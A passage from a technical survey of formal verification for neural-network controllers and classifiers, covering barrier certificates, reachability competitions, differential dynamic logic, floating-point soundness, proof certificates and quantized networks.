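where ε is a small margin. At c = 3 the slope of this term is 4c − 4 = 8, and a gradient step of size 0.1 moves c to 2.2. The next step moves it to 1.72, where the loss is zero. CEGIS could approach c = 2 forever, but the margin rules that out here.

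For a real network, the program must first locate the edge, where b is zero, and this edge moves whenever the weights change. The program repeatedly splits the state space, discards every piece on which b cannot be zero, and encloses the rest in zonotopes. Training is not guaranteed to end, and if the enclosures are too loose, the loss stays positive even for a valid barrier.

In the experiments, training with sets succeeded in all ten runs on each of the 13 systems, with settings chosen separately for each system. It was faster than FOSSIL on nine of them. For the linear system with eight states, it took 1.0 second on average, compared with 47.7 seconds for FOSSIL. For a system with two states and an exponential term, it took 19.0 seconds, while FOSSIL took 0.1.

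The results for systems with many state variables are less impressive than they look, because for every system with more than three, the network was a single linear layer. This made b a linear function and the boundary it defines a plane. In the linear systems with four, six and eight state variables, the starting and unsafe states lie near opposite corners of a cube, so a plane separates them easily.

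Li and colleagues apply certified training, which also helps with image classifiers, to control conditions. They divide the region into boxes, train the network to raise any negative lower bounds, and split the boxes still unproved. For a model of a drone moving in a vertical plane, the verifier checked the resulting network five times faster than one trained with CEGIS.

The table collects the main results. The papers used different computers, and only the times for training with sets include the training.

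| Method | Source | States | Certificate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | Zhang and colleagues | 3 | Polynomial of degree 2 | 247 s |
| Sums of squares | Zhang and colleagues | 3 | The same polynomial | 11 s |
| dReal | Vertovec and colleagues | 2 to 4 | 64 + 64 tanh | 635 s and 1,820 s, one timeout |
| Linear bounds | Vertovec and colleagues | 2 to 4 | 64 + 64 tanh | 1.7 s to 2,147 s |
| Linear bounds | Vertovec and colleagues | 2 to 4 | 128 + 256 + 128 tanh | 145 s |
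| Region walk | Ren and colleagues | 3 | 96 + 96 ReLUs | 19,686 s |
| Region walk | Ren and colleagues | 4 | 48 ReLUs | 9,993 s |
| Region walk | Ren and colleagues | 6 | 20 ReLUs | 19,842 s |
| Training with sets | Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 2 | 5 + 5 hidden neurons | 19 s |
| Training with sets | Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 9 | Linear function | 1.1 s |

### Polynomial or neural certificates

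The usual argument for neural certificates is that they can take shapes that low-degree polynomials cannot. A standard example is the Darboux system, which has two states and quadratic dynamics. According to earlier work cited by Vertovec and colleagues, semidefinite methods find no barrier of degree below 6 for this system. Kranzlmüller and colleagues found a neural barrier with a single hidden layer of eight neurons, in 5.2 seconds on average.

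Degree 6 is manageable with so few states, however. The Gram matrix of a polynomial of degree 6 is 10 × 10 for two states and 165 × 165 for eight. The proofs for neural certificates in the table cover systems with at most nine states, and polynomials of moderate degree are still practical at that size. PRoTECT, a sum-of-squares tool in the comparison by Kranzlmüller and colleagues, took 0.8, 7.7 and 67.8 seconds on the linear systems with four, six and eight states, and succeeded every time.

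PRoTECT could not handle the systems whose dynamics contain sines or exponentials. A linear certificate was enough for the four systems with sines, so the difficulty there came from the dynamics rather than the form of the certificate. A polynomial barrier checked with dReal or linear bounds would avoid both the restriction to polynomial dynamics and the computation that a large network requires.

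It can also be harder to train a larger network that passes verification. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried three architectures on the linear system with four states. The linear function succeeded in every run, one hidden layer in 40 to 90 percent of runs, depending on how finely the program divided the edge, and two hidden layers in 30 to 50 percent. The order was reversed for the two-state system with an exponential term, where the linear function never succeeded and two hidden layers succeeded in 90 percent of runs with the best setting.

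A more flexible barrier may also certify a larger set of safe states. Vertovec and colleagues report that their tanh barrier for the Darboux system covers more states than an earlier ReLU barrier. They do not compare it with a polynomial barrier of degree 6 or higher, so it remains unknown how much a network improves on polynomials for this system.

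## Safety over a fixed time and over unlimited time

*Reachability analysis* can also verify a control loop without a Lyapunov or barrier function, by following all of the loop's runs at once. It starts from the set X₀ of permitted starting states, computes a set X₁ that contains every state the loop can reach after one step, computes X₂ from X₁, and so on. If none of the sets up to step N contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for N steps, but it may be unsafe at step N + 1. The sets may include states that no run reaches, so a set that contains an unsafe state doesn't prove the loop unsafe unless a simulation finds a run that enters an unsafe state.

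### Why enclosures grow

If the controller in Example B acts every 0.1 units of time, then x⁺ = x + 0.1(x³ + u) approximates the plant. With u = −2x, this becomes x⁺ = 0.8x + 0.1x³, which maps the interval [0.5, 1] to [0.4125, 0.9].

A program that bounds x, x³ and u separately gets [0.3125, 1] instead. After the second step it gets about [0.116, 1.038], which includes states above 1, although no run leaves [−1, 1]. The control input u cancels part of x, but the program adds the uncertainty in u to that in x. The interval's width therefore grows by at least 20 percent per step, or more than 38-fold in 20 steps.

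A *Taylor model* avoids most of this growth by describing the set with a polynomial plus an error interval. Write the starting states as x = 0.75 + 0.25s, with s between −1 and 1. Inserting this into the loop gives, with rounded coefficients,

x⁺ = 0.642 + 0.242s + 0.014s² + 0.002s³.

A Taylor model of degree 1 keeps the first two terms and encloses the others in an interval from −0.0016 to 0.0157. The resulting range is [0.398, 0.9], close to the true range. Later steps use the same s, so they preserve the dependence on the starting state.

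*Polynomial zonotopes* use the same idea to describe shapes. An ordinary zonotope has flat sides, but a polynomial zonotope can be curved because it can multiply its directions by products such as s² or s₁s₂. Keeping all four terms above would describe x⁺ exactly, but the polynomial's degree would grow to 9 at the second step and 27 at the third. Every tool soon has to move terms into the error, which then carries into each later step.

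If the set contains 0, the linear bounds on the network also add error. The shape of the enclosure can add error too. If an axis-aligned square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest axis-aligned box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. After eight such turns, with a new box drawn around the previous one each time, the enclosure is 16 times as wide, although the true set has stayed the same size.

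### The 2026 competition for control loops

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four reachability tools on 12 benchmarks. None of the tools is an SMT or sum-of-squares solver.

- CORA encloses both the plant and the network with polynomial zonotopes.
- CROWN-Reach uses Taylor models for the plant and inserts linear bounds on the network, computed with the library behind α,β-CROWN.
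- JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but zonotopes for the network.
- immrax uses intervals or polytopes, together with linear bounds on the network.

In the cruise control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and for 5 seconds the gap between the cars must stay above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. All four tools proved this in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds.

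The table lists this benchmark and some harder ones. "Not proved" means the tool tried without success, and a dash means the report gives no result.

| Benchmark | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.12 s | 0.49 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | – | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
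| Quadrotor | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | not proved | – | – | not proved |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables and must reach a narrow band of altitudes and stay there. CROWN-Reach proved this only after dividing the starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove it only for ranges of position and velocity 100 times narrower than required.

Nobody has solved the spacecraft docking problem, although its dynamics are simple and linear and its network has two layers of 256 neurons. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. CORA's enclosure "explodes over time", while Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the nonlinear speed limit. The small safety margin probably contributes. A permitted run can start at a speed of 0.396 where the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that overestimates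 the speed by 2 percent already includes violations. JuliaReach proved the property in 7 seconds for a version with half the range of starting velocities.

The number of steps also matters. In one benchmark, a cart balances a pole for 10 seconds with a decision every 0.02 seconds, which makes 500 control steps. CORA verified this benchmark only after shrinking each starting range to 40 percent of its length.

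The way a model represents time can change the verification result. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the network normally holds its output constant between readings, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that this control loop is correct. immrax models the network as reacting continuously and found a violation under that assumption.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, replaced the pendulum's differential equation with discrete steps, and the property failed there too. Their tool, CLIPPER, treats all time steps as one computation graph and applies branch-and-bound to it. It can split a ReLU or the range of a state at any step. With the same number of pieces, splitting states at later steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

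On discrete versions of the 2025 benchmarks, CLIPPER produced a proof or a usable enclosure for 10 of 12 instances, and CORA for 8. CLIPPER verified cruise control in 0.5 seconds, while two MILP-based tools took 12 and 111 seconds. The MILP method in *OVERT* (2021) was much more sensitive to the binary variables for the network than to those for the plant, which helps to explain why such tools struggle with larger controllers. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on three instances in which the direction of travel turns, and Akinwande and colleagues suspect that CLIPPER's axis-aligned boxes are the reason. No tool solved the discrete quadrotor or docking benchmarks.

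### From one step to unlimited time

For the discrete version of Example B, one step is enough to prove safety forever. If x is in [−1, 1], then 0.8x + 0.1x³ is in [−0.9, 0.9], so by induction no run leaves [−1, 1]. The same argument works for any network whose output u satisfies

−1 ≤ x + 0.1x³ + 0.1u ≤ 1 for every x in [−1, 1].

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a safety proof that control engineers already have. Its method, VerSAILLE, derives from this proof a condition that the network must meet. The condition is a property of the network alone, and no enclosure errors accumulate. Like VerSAILLE, barrier functions rely on induction, but the methods for learned barriers must first find the function.

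*Differential dynamic logic* (dL) is a logic for programs that combine discrete decisions with differential equations. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. For cruise control, the claim is

start → [(control; plant)*] p > 0,

where p is the gap to the car ahead and the star means any number of repetitions. "Control" stands for a *control envelope*, a rule that may allow many actions in the same state. The network will later choose among them.

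Let v be the rate at which the gap changes, so v is negative while the cars approach each other. The controller chooses the relative acceleration a at least once every T seconds. Full braking is a = B.

1. An engineer finds an invariant. During full braking the gap shrinks by v²/(2B) before the cars stop approaching, so the invariant is p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v².
2. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows another acceleration a if the invariant will still hold after T seconds, that is, if 2B(p + Tv + T²a/2) > (v + Ta)². A further condition ensures that the gap does not close and reopen in between.
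3. The engineer proves the claim for the whole envelope in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for dL.
4. A method called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates each state to the permitted actions.
5. A network verifier checks that the network's action satisfies this formula in every state that satisfies the invariant.

Teuber and colleagues prove that if the last check succeeds, the loop with the network is safe for unlimited time. After retraining, only this check has to be repeated.

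The experiments use B = 100 and T = 0.1. If p = 5 and v = −25, then 2Bp = 1,000 and v² = 625, so the invariant holds. Coasting (a = 0) would reduce the gap to 2.5 after 0.1 seconds, and the invariant would fail because 2B · 2.5 = 500 is less than 625. The network's output a must therefore be above about 21.6.

Polynomial SMT solvers can also help with the dL proof, because the proof reduces to formulas over the real numbers. SMT-LIB, the public library of SMT problems, includes formulas from an earlier KeYmaera proof about cruise control.

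### Mosaic

The condition on the network contains polynomials and a complicated mix of "and" and "or", but the network verifiers that Teuber and colleagues use accept only linear constraints in a fixed format. Their second method, Mosaic, makes it possible to check the condition with these verifiers in four steps.

First, it adds linear approximations of each polynomial constraint, using the method from *OVERT*. For example, p ≥ v²/200 holds for v between 0 and 50 if p ≥ 12.5, and for v between 50 and 100 if p ≥ 50. The original constraint stays in the formula for later use.

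Second, Mosaic divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions and collects all forbidden outputs for each region. A standard DPLL(T) search would list every combination of input region and forbidden output separately, so the verifier would analyze the same inputs many times. For one collision-avoidance network, this step reduced up to 39 trillion combinations to about 19,000 queries.

Third, an ordinary verifier, nnenum, searches each region for counterexamples to the linear constraints. Some of these counterexamples may satisfy the original polynomial condition and violate only its approximation.

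Fourth, Mosaic extends each counterexample to the region in which all ReLUs keep their current state. In that region, it can replace the network with a linear function and use Z3 to check for violations of the original polynomial condition. Z3's problem has one variable per network input, regardless of the number of neurons. If there is no violation, Mosaic discards the region and continues with the others.

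The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions on a bounded range. It uses approximations to save time. On the larger cruise control network, they cut the running time from 228 to 87 seconds and the number of false counterexample regions from 5,658 to 1,889. A finer approximation took 300 seconds, which is longer than using none.

### Cars, aircraft and an airship

Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic in a tool called N3V and ran it on a laptop processor.

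| Controller | ReLUs | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 256 | Unsafe for about 3% of inputs | 87 s |
| Cruise control, retrained | 256 | Safe except at very small gaps | 124 s |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 270 | Safe | 0.35 h |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 270 | Safe | 0.28 h |
| Aircraft, after six other advisories | 270 each | Unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 h each |
| Airship in wind | not given | Potentially unsafe | 4.1 h |

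The cruise control analysis covers gaps p from 0 to 100 and relative speeds v from −200 to 200. One of the crashes begins near p = 5 and v = −25, where the network does not brake hard enough. Teuber and colleagues then retrained the network, starting about 13 percent of the training runs in the regions with counterexamples. After two rounds, the only states not proved safe had a gap of at most 0.08 and a relative speed between −2 and 0.1, and a simple emergency brake could handle these.

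The aircraft system uses a different network for each previous advisory to the pilot. The analysis covers intruders in level flight, height differences of up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet. In one counterexample, the previous advisory was to climb and the new advisory is to descend. Six seconds later, the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The proof for "do not climb" depended on Z3, because the linear approximations alone produced false counterexamples. For intruders that are themselves climbing or descending, a partial analysis found counterexamples even for the two networks listed as safe.

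ARCH-COMP has a smaller version of this problem, with 100 ReLUs per network. It covers ten seconds, starts with the intruder 129 to 133 feet below, and considers four vertical speeds. CORA decided each case in under 0.3 seconds, but even proofs of every case would cover only a small fraction of the states that N3V examined.

The airship example supports using verification in addition to testing. The controller completed 30,000 test steps without a crash, but N3V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space and produced 72 concrete counterexample regions. The tests used uniformly random wind, which almost never produces the sequences of gusts that cause a crash.

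### Comparisons with other tools

Teuber and colleagues also tried four reachability tools on their larger cruise control network, on 0.009 percent of the states that N3V covers. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR proved nothing. SMT solvers also failed to prove the condition for the whole network. MathSAT, dReal and cvc5 ran out of time after 12 hours, Mathematica ran out of memory, and Z3 and Z3++ returned "unknown".

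The SMT comparison is fair because every solver received the same condition. The comparison with reachability tools is less even because those tools had to analyze the plant, which the dL proof had already covered before N3V started. The reachability tools were also versions from around 2022. In the ARCH-COMP results, current tools can verify 5 seconds of cruise control almost immediately, although for a different plant and a much smaller set of starting states. For a new system without a known invariant, reachability analysis may be the only one of the two methods that is ready to use.

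### What the proof assumes

A proof of safety over unlimited time covers only runs that match the model. The cruise control model assumes that the following car reaches its new acceleration instantly and that the car ahead drives at constant speed. The proof therefore does not cover sudden braking by the car ahead, which the 5-second ARCH-COMP benchmark tests. The limit B = 100 is also unrealistic for a car because, in metres and seconds, it is about ten times the acceleration of gravity. The guarantee also ends if a run leaves the analyzed ranges of gap and speed.

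Safety depends just as much on the control period. At p = 5.7 and v = −25, the envelope allows the car to coast for 0.1 seconds. The gap is then 3.2, which is enough because the car needs 3.125 to stop under full braking. If the next decision comes after 0.2 seconds instead, the gap is 0.7 and a crash is unavoidable.

An experiment in *NNV* (2020) shows how much can depend on the plant model. A cruise control network was trained on a linear model of the car and worked quite well on that model. With a nonlinear model, the verifier found the loop unsafe in every case tested. A proof in dL would not remove this problem, because it also applies only to a model.

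### Nonlinear cruise control at VNN-COMP 2026

General network verifiers are also beginning to handle nonlinear conditions. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express them directly, and the extended track of VNN-COMP 2026 included a 50-instance benchmark on nonlinear adaptive cruise control. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, Vibecheck and PyRAT 49 each, n2v 39 and NNV 19.

Judging by these numbers, the leading verifiers may no longer need a separate method such as Mosaic for such problems. But the competition report does not yet describe the networks or properties, so it is unclear whether the instances are as hard as those of Teuber and colleagues. The tools' answers also conflict on at least one instance, since one tool proved 34 instances and another reported counterexamples for 17.

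## Numerical error and proofs that can be checked

Verifiers prove statements about real numbers, but most of them compute in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits. Deployed networks usually use floating-point arithmetic too. Rounding can therefore cause errors both in the search for a proof and when the network runs.

### A margin that changes sign

Single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits of a number. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. Suppose that the last layer of a classifier computes the margin between the correct class and a rival as

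2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ − 0.5.

The exact value is 0.5, so the correct class wins. A computer that works from left to right in single precision gets 2²⁴ after the addition, then 0, then −0.5, so the rival wins. If it subtracts 2²⁴ before it adds 1, it gets 0.5. Double precision gives 0.5 in either order but has the same problem if 2⁵³ replaces 2²⁴.

Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, and the rounding error in a sum has a standard bound. In any order of addition, the error for n numbers is at most about (n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the bound is about 0.006, so rounding in this sum is too small to eliminate a margin of 0.01. For the four numbers above, the bound is 6. Errors from earlier layers are additional.

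### Exact networks and deployed networks

In one of the first attacks of this kind, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard produced evidence that both MIPVerify, which uses MILP, and CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, were unsound. Another early attack, by Zombori and colleagues in 2021, exploited numerical errors inside the MILP solver itself.

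A verifier that tracks its own rounding can avoid errors in its search for a proof, but the proof may still not hold for the network as it runs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity prove that *theoretical soundness*, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, does not imply *practical soundness*, which concerns the network as a particular machine computes it.

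For example, suppose a verifier computes the margin above with intervals and always rounds outwards. If it subtracts 2²⁴ first, every step is exact and it returns the interval [0.5, 0.5]. This interval contains the exact margin but not the −0.5 that a deployed network may compute. To be safe, the verifier would have to cover every order of addition the machine might use, and parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity know of no verifier that is sound under these conditions.

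An attacker can use the same effect to hide a backdoor. The neuron

ReLU(1 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴))

is always 0 in exact arithmetic, but it is 1 in single precision if the computer works from left to right. Later layers can use this signal to swap the classes. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

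Such attacks require someone to design the weights and know the machine that will run the network. They matter most to users who verify networks from untrusted suppliers. For an ordinary trained network, rounding is much less likely to invalidate a proof with a comfortable margin.

### Rounding in semidefinite programs

An SDP solver returns a Gram matrix Q that reproduces the polynomial only approximately. For the earlier example p = x⁴ − x² + 1, the solver might return −0.74999 as the entry for 1 and x², and 0.50001 as the diagonal entry for x. Multiplying out then gives x⁴ − 0.99997x² + 1 instead of p.

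Roux describes two ways to obtain a proof from such a matrix. One is to round Q to rational numbers that satisfy the equations exactly, and then to check in exact arithmetic that it has no negative eigenvalue. Here −0.74999 becomes −3/4, the equations turn the other entry into 1/2, and the result is

p = (x² − 3/4)² + x²/2 + 7/16.

The other way leaves Q as it is and shows that an exact solution exists nearby. If Q has s rows and no entry needs a correction larger than ε, such a solution exists when every eigenvalue of Q is at least sε. In the example, the smallest eigenvalue is about 1/4 and s = 3, so even corrections of 0.08 would be harmless. This check can run in floating-point arithmetic with a bound on its rounding error, which is much faster than computing with exact fractions.

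On 168 problems from control programs, optimization and geometry, Alt-Ergo proved 163 with the nearby-solution check alone and only 36 with rational rounding alone. On 320 problems from KeYmaera proofs, it proved 278 with the nearby-solution check and 291 with rational rounding. Rational rounding can handle some equations and strict inequalities, which the nearby-solution check cannot. Roux recommends trying the nearby-solution check first, then rational rounding if the problem is small.

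Both methods have trouble with claims that leave no slack, such as s ≤ 1 in Example A. The output is exactly 1 at x = 1, so every square in the certificate must be zero there. This forces Q to have an eigenvalue of zero, which the slightest error can make negative. The nearby-solution check then almost never works. Rounding works only if it produces exactly the right fractions, as it could in Example A, where a certificate with whole-number coefficients exists. But Claus Scheiderer has shown that some polynomials with rational coefficients can be written as sums of squares only if the squared polynomials are allowed irrational coefficients. A practical remedy is to prove a slightly weaker claim, such as s ≤ 1.001, for which Q can be chosen with only positive eigenvalues.

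### Rounding in the other methods

MILP solvers accept small violations of their constraints. Suppose a solver treats the binary variable a = 10⁻⁵ as 0, and the upper bound on a ReLU's input is u = 10⁶. The constraint y ≤ ua then allows an inactive ReLU to output 10. This kind of error produces false counterexamples, but running the network on them shows that they are false.

A linear solver's stopping rule can lead to a false proof. The solver may stop when no variable can raise the objective by more than 10⁻⁶ per unit. If some variable can still move by a million units, the reported maximum may be 1 too low. Tight bounds on the neurons reduce this error. A verifier can also take the solver's multipliers, which are the weights used to add up the constraints, and recompute the bound from them in exact arithmetic. Any nonnegative multipliers for the inequalities give a valid bound, even if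 they are poorly chosen.

Bound propagation on GPUs usually runs in 32-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors can make the computed bounds wrong. In branch-and-bound, wrongly discarding one subproblem among millions invalidates the proof. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up would keep the bounds valid, but common deep-learning libraries do not support this. α,β-CROWN can switch to 64-bit arithmetic, which reduces rounding errors but does not eliminate them. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers state floating-point soundness only for runs on a CPU.

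Gröbner bases and cylindrical algebraic decomposition avoid rounding, but they need exact coefficients. Trained weights qualify because every floating-point number is a fraction. For example, single precision stores 0.1 as 13,421,773/2²⁷. These fractions grow quickly when multiplied, and a product of ten such weights has the denominator 2²⁷⁰. Measured constants and functions such as tanh must first be enclosed between exact bounds. The result is then exact for the network in real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds, so its outputs can differ.

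### Wrong answers at VNN-COMP 2026

Ladner and colleagues count each tool's incorrect results in the regular track of the 2026 competition, combining wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on sentence classification |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classification, 8 on SoundnessBench |
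| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Encoded logical formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted images, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | Encoded logical formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. Most of these errors probably have little to do with rounding. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted counterexamples. SobolBox bases its "unsatisfiable" answers on a search over samples, and its developer calls them "high-confidence but unsound".

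The competition also changed how it checks counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In Example A, s ≤ 1 holds on [−1, 1], but with an input tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the input x = 1.00005 would have counted as a counterexample.

Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. A fixed version of ONNX Runtime then computes the output. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives full points, but its answer does not count against a tool that proved the property. This may explain the conflicting answers on nonlinear cruise control, for which no tool received a penalty. The rule makes borderline decisions reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output is itself rounded.

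Disagreement between tools reveals a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench for this reason. Some of its 60 properties have counterexamples planted where the usual gradient search is unlikely to find them. SuperSimple's gradient search found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39. No tool proved more than 14 properties, so the remaining 46 are probably all false. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result in the track was on this benchmark.

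### Proof trees

A benchmark can expose an unsound verifier, but showing that a particular answer is right requires a certificate from the verifier. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method for producing certificates in verifiers that split cases and solve linear programs. The method is part of Marabou and uses Farkas' lemma. Under this lemma, contradictory linear constraints always have a weighted sum that is plainly impossible.

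Take the case of Example A in which the first ReLU is active and the second inactive, and suppose that s ≥ 1.01. The equations are y₁ − x = 0 and y₁ + y₂ − s = 0, and the bounds are x ≤ 1, y₂ ≤ 0 and s ≥ 1.01. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

x + y₂ − s = 0.

But the bounds make the left-hand side at most 1 + 0 − 1.01 = −0.01, so the case is impossible. The certificate consists of the two weights, −1 and 1. The solver may need many steps to find such weights, but a checker only has to add up the weighted equations and insert the bounds.

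A full proof is a tree. Each inner node splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases, or splits the range of a variable, and each leaf holds the weights that refute its case. Example A needs four leaves if the proof splits both ReLUs, but only two if the proof may also contain *bound lemmas*, which derive a new bound from a ReLU without a split. For example, if the input of the second ReLU is at most 0, so is its output. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes these lemmas.

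NeuralSAT's search also suits this format. The proof of x₅ ≤ 0 in its earlier example needs only two leaves, one for each state of x₄. When x₄ is active, the constraint x₃ ≥ −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 is enough to prove x₅ ≤ −0.5, so the proof does not have to split on x₃.

A checker can ignore the guesses, restarts and learned clauses that led to this tree. Duong and colleagues discussed proof generation for NeuralSAT in 2023 and have since published a method for generating and checking proofs. They also note that listing the constraints a proof needs can help users understand why an unexpected property holds. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal of the competition is to require proofs for "unsatisfiable" answers.

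### A verified checker

Marabou's original checker is far simpler than Marabou. It walks through the tree and computes weighted sums, without division. But it is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, and nobody has proved it correct.

In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with a checker that computes with exact numbers, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could prove a theorem about the code they run: if the checker accepts a tree, the query has no solution. The proof uses Farkas' lemma to rule out a solution at each leaf. At each split, it shows that every solution of the parent case also solves one of the two child cases, so if neither child has a solution, the parent has none.

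The checker accepted all 456 proofs in a test on a collision-prediction network with 137 ReLUs and a robot controller with 32. The C++ checker also accepted all of them.

| Average time per query | Collision prediction | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the answer | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The verified checker thus took more than four times as long as the original search. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that its simple list structures are one reason and that better data structures would make it much faster. The test left out the 50 proofs of 5 megabytes or more, and Marabou had to run without bound lemmas. The checker takes the query as given, so it would not catch an error in translating the network or the property into equations.

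### Proof trees and sums of squares

The sum-of-squares identity for Example A covers all cases in one line, while the tree needs at least two leaves. For larger problems, which proof is smaller depends on the number of splits. In Marabou's encoding, an ACAS Xu network has about 605 equations, two for each ReLU and one for each output, so a leaf contains up to 605 weights. At 8 bytes per weight, a tree with 1,000 leaves takes about 5 megabytes. A full Gram matrix of degree 4 for the same network would take almost 9 gigabytes, as much as a tree with 1.8 million leaves.

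The Gram matrix is the better format for small nonlinear problems. For a polynomial of degree 4 in 20 variables, it has 26,796 distinct entries and takes about 0.2 megabytes. Checking its eigenvalues in floating-point arithmetic requires about four million multiplications, which takes milliseconds, though exact fractions take longer. A Farkas tree could not express such a proof directly, because its leaves contain only linear arguments.

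*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A Gram matrix of fixed degree does not grow this way, but the required degree may be high. Changing the format is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. Verification is NP-complete, so if every true property had a short certificate that is quick to check, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

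### Quantized networks

Many devices run quantized networks, often with 8-bit integers. A neuron multiplies and adds integers, divides the result by a power of 2, rounds it down and caps it. The order of addition no longer affects the result, so the function the device computes is precisely defined.

The quantized network can differ considerably from the original. Suppose two neurons each compute half of the input, and the output is their sum. For the input 3, the exact output is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, but the quantized network rounds each half down to 1 and outputs 2. A proof that the original network outputs at least 3 for this input is therefore not valid for the quantized network.

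Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) prove in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that bit-exact verification is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This class is probably much larger than NP. Their proof encodes formulas of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that ...". An integer with 2ᵏ bits can store a whole truth table for such a formula, although writing the width 2ᵏ takes only k + 1 binary digits.

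Henzinger and colleagues think this result explains why verifiers can handle only small quantized networks, but the argument needs extremely wide integers. With a fixed width such as 8 bits, the problem stays in NP because a counterexample is short and can be confirmed by running the network once. A more convincing reason for the difficulty is that rounding turns the two straight pieces of a ReLU into a staircase, and a linear program would need a separate case for each step.

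Verifiers for quantized networks therefore often translate the whole computation into logic on bits and pass it to an SMT solver. Henzinger and colleagues made this translation smaller by fixing values known in advance, using as few bits as possible for each variable and removing duplicate calculations. Their method was up to three orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones. Networks with 1-bit weights or activations remain hard for general verifiers. VNN-COMP 2026 included 45 robustness properties of such networks that recognize traffic signs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, but no tool proved any of the other nine.

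## From a proved formula to a safety claim

A proof covers only the formula given to the verifier, while an operator wants to know about aircraft, cars or conversations. Drawing conclusions about these from the proof requires premises that no solver checks.

### One aircraft encounter in detail

VerticalCAS is the small collision-avoidance benchmark from ARCH-COMP. Its state includes the intruder's altitude h relative to the own aircraft, in feet, and the own aircraft's climb rate v, in feet per second. It also includes the time τ until the two aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. Every second a network issues an advisory, and the pilot responds with an acceleration a, so that h⁺ = h − v − a/2 and v⁺ = v + a. In one of the cases that Sasaki and colleagues report, CORA proved that

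|h(k)| > 100 for k = 1, …, 10

for every h(0) in [−133, −129], with v(0) = −19.5, τ(0) = 25 and "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory. The proof assumes that the pilot always picks the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

The operator wants to claim that aircraft with this system never have a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of another aircraft. The table lists the gaps between the proof and this claim.

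| | In the proof | In the air |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The first 10 seconds | Until the aircraft have passed each other |
| Start | A four-foot band, one descent rate, one previous advisory | Any encounter |
| Pilot | Reacts at once | May react late or not at all |
| Intruder | Flies level on a fixed course | May turn, climb or descend |
| Sensors | Exact | Rounded and noisy |
| Software | Nine networks and a few equations | Compiled code, including the code that selects the network |

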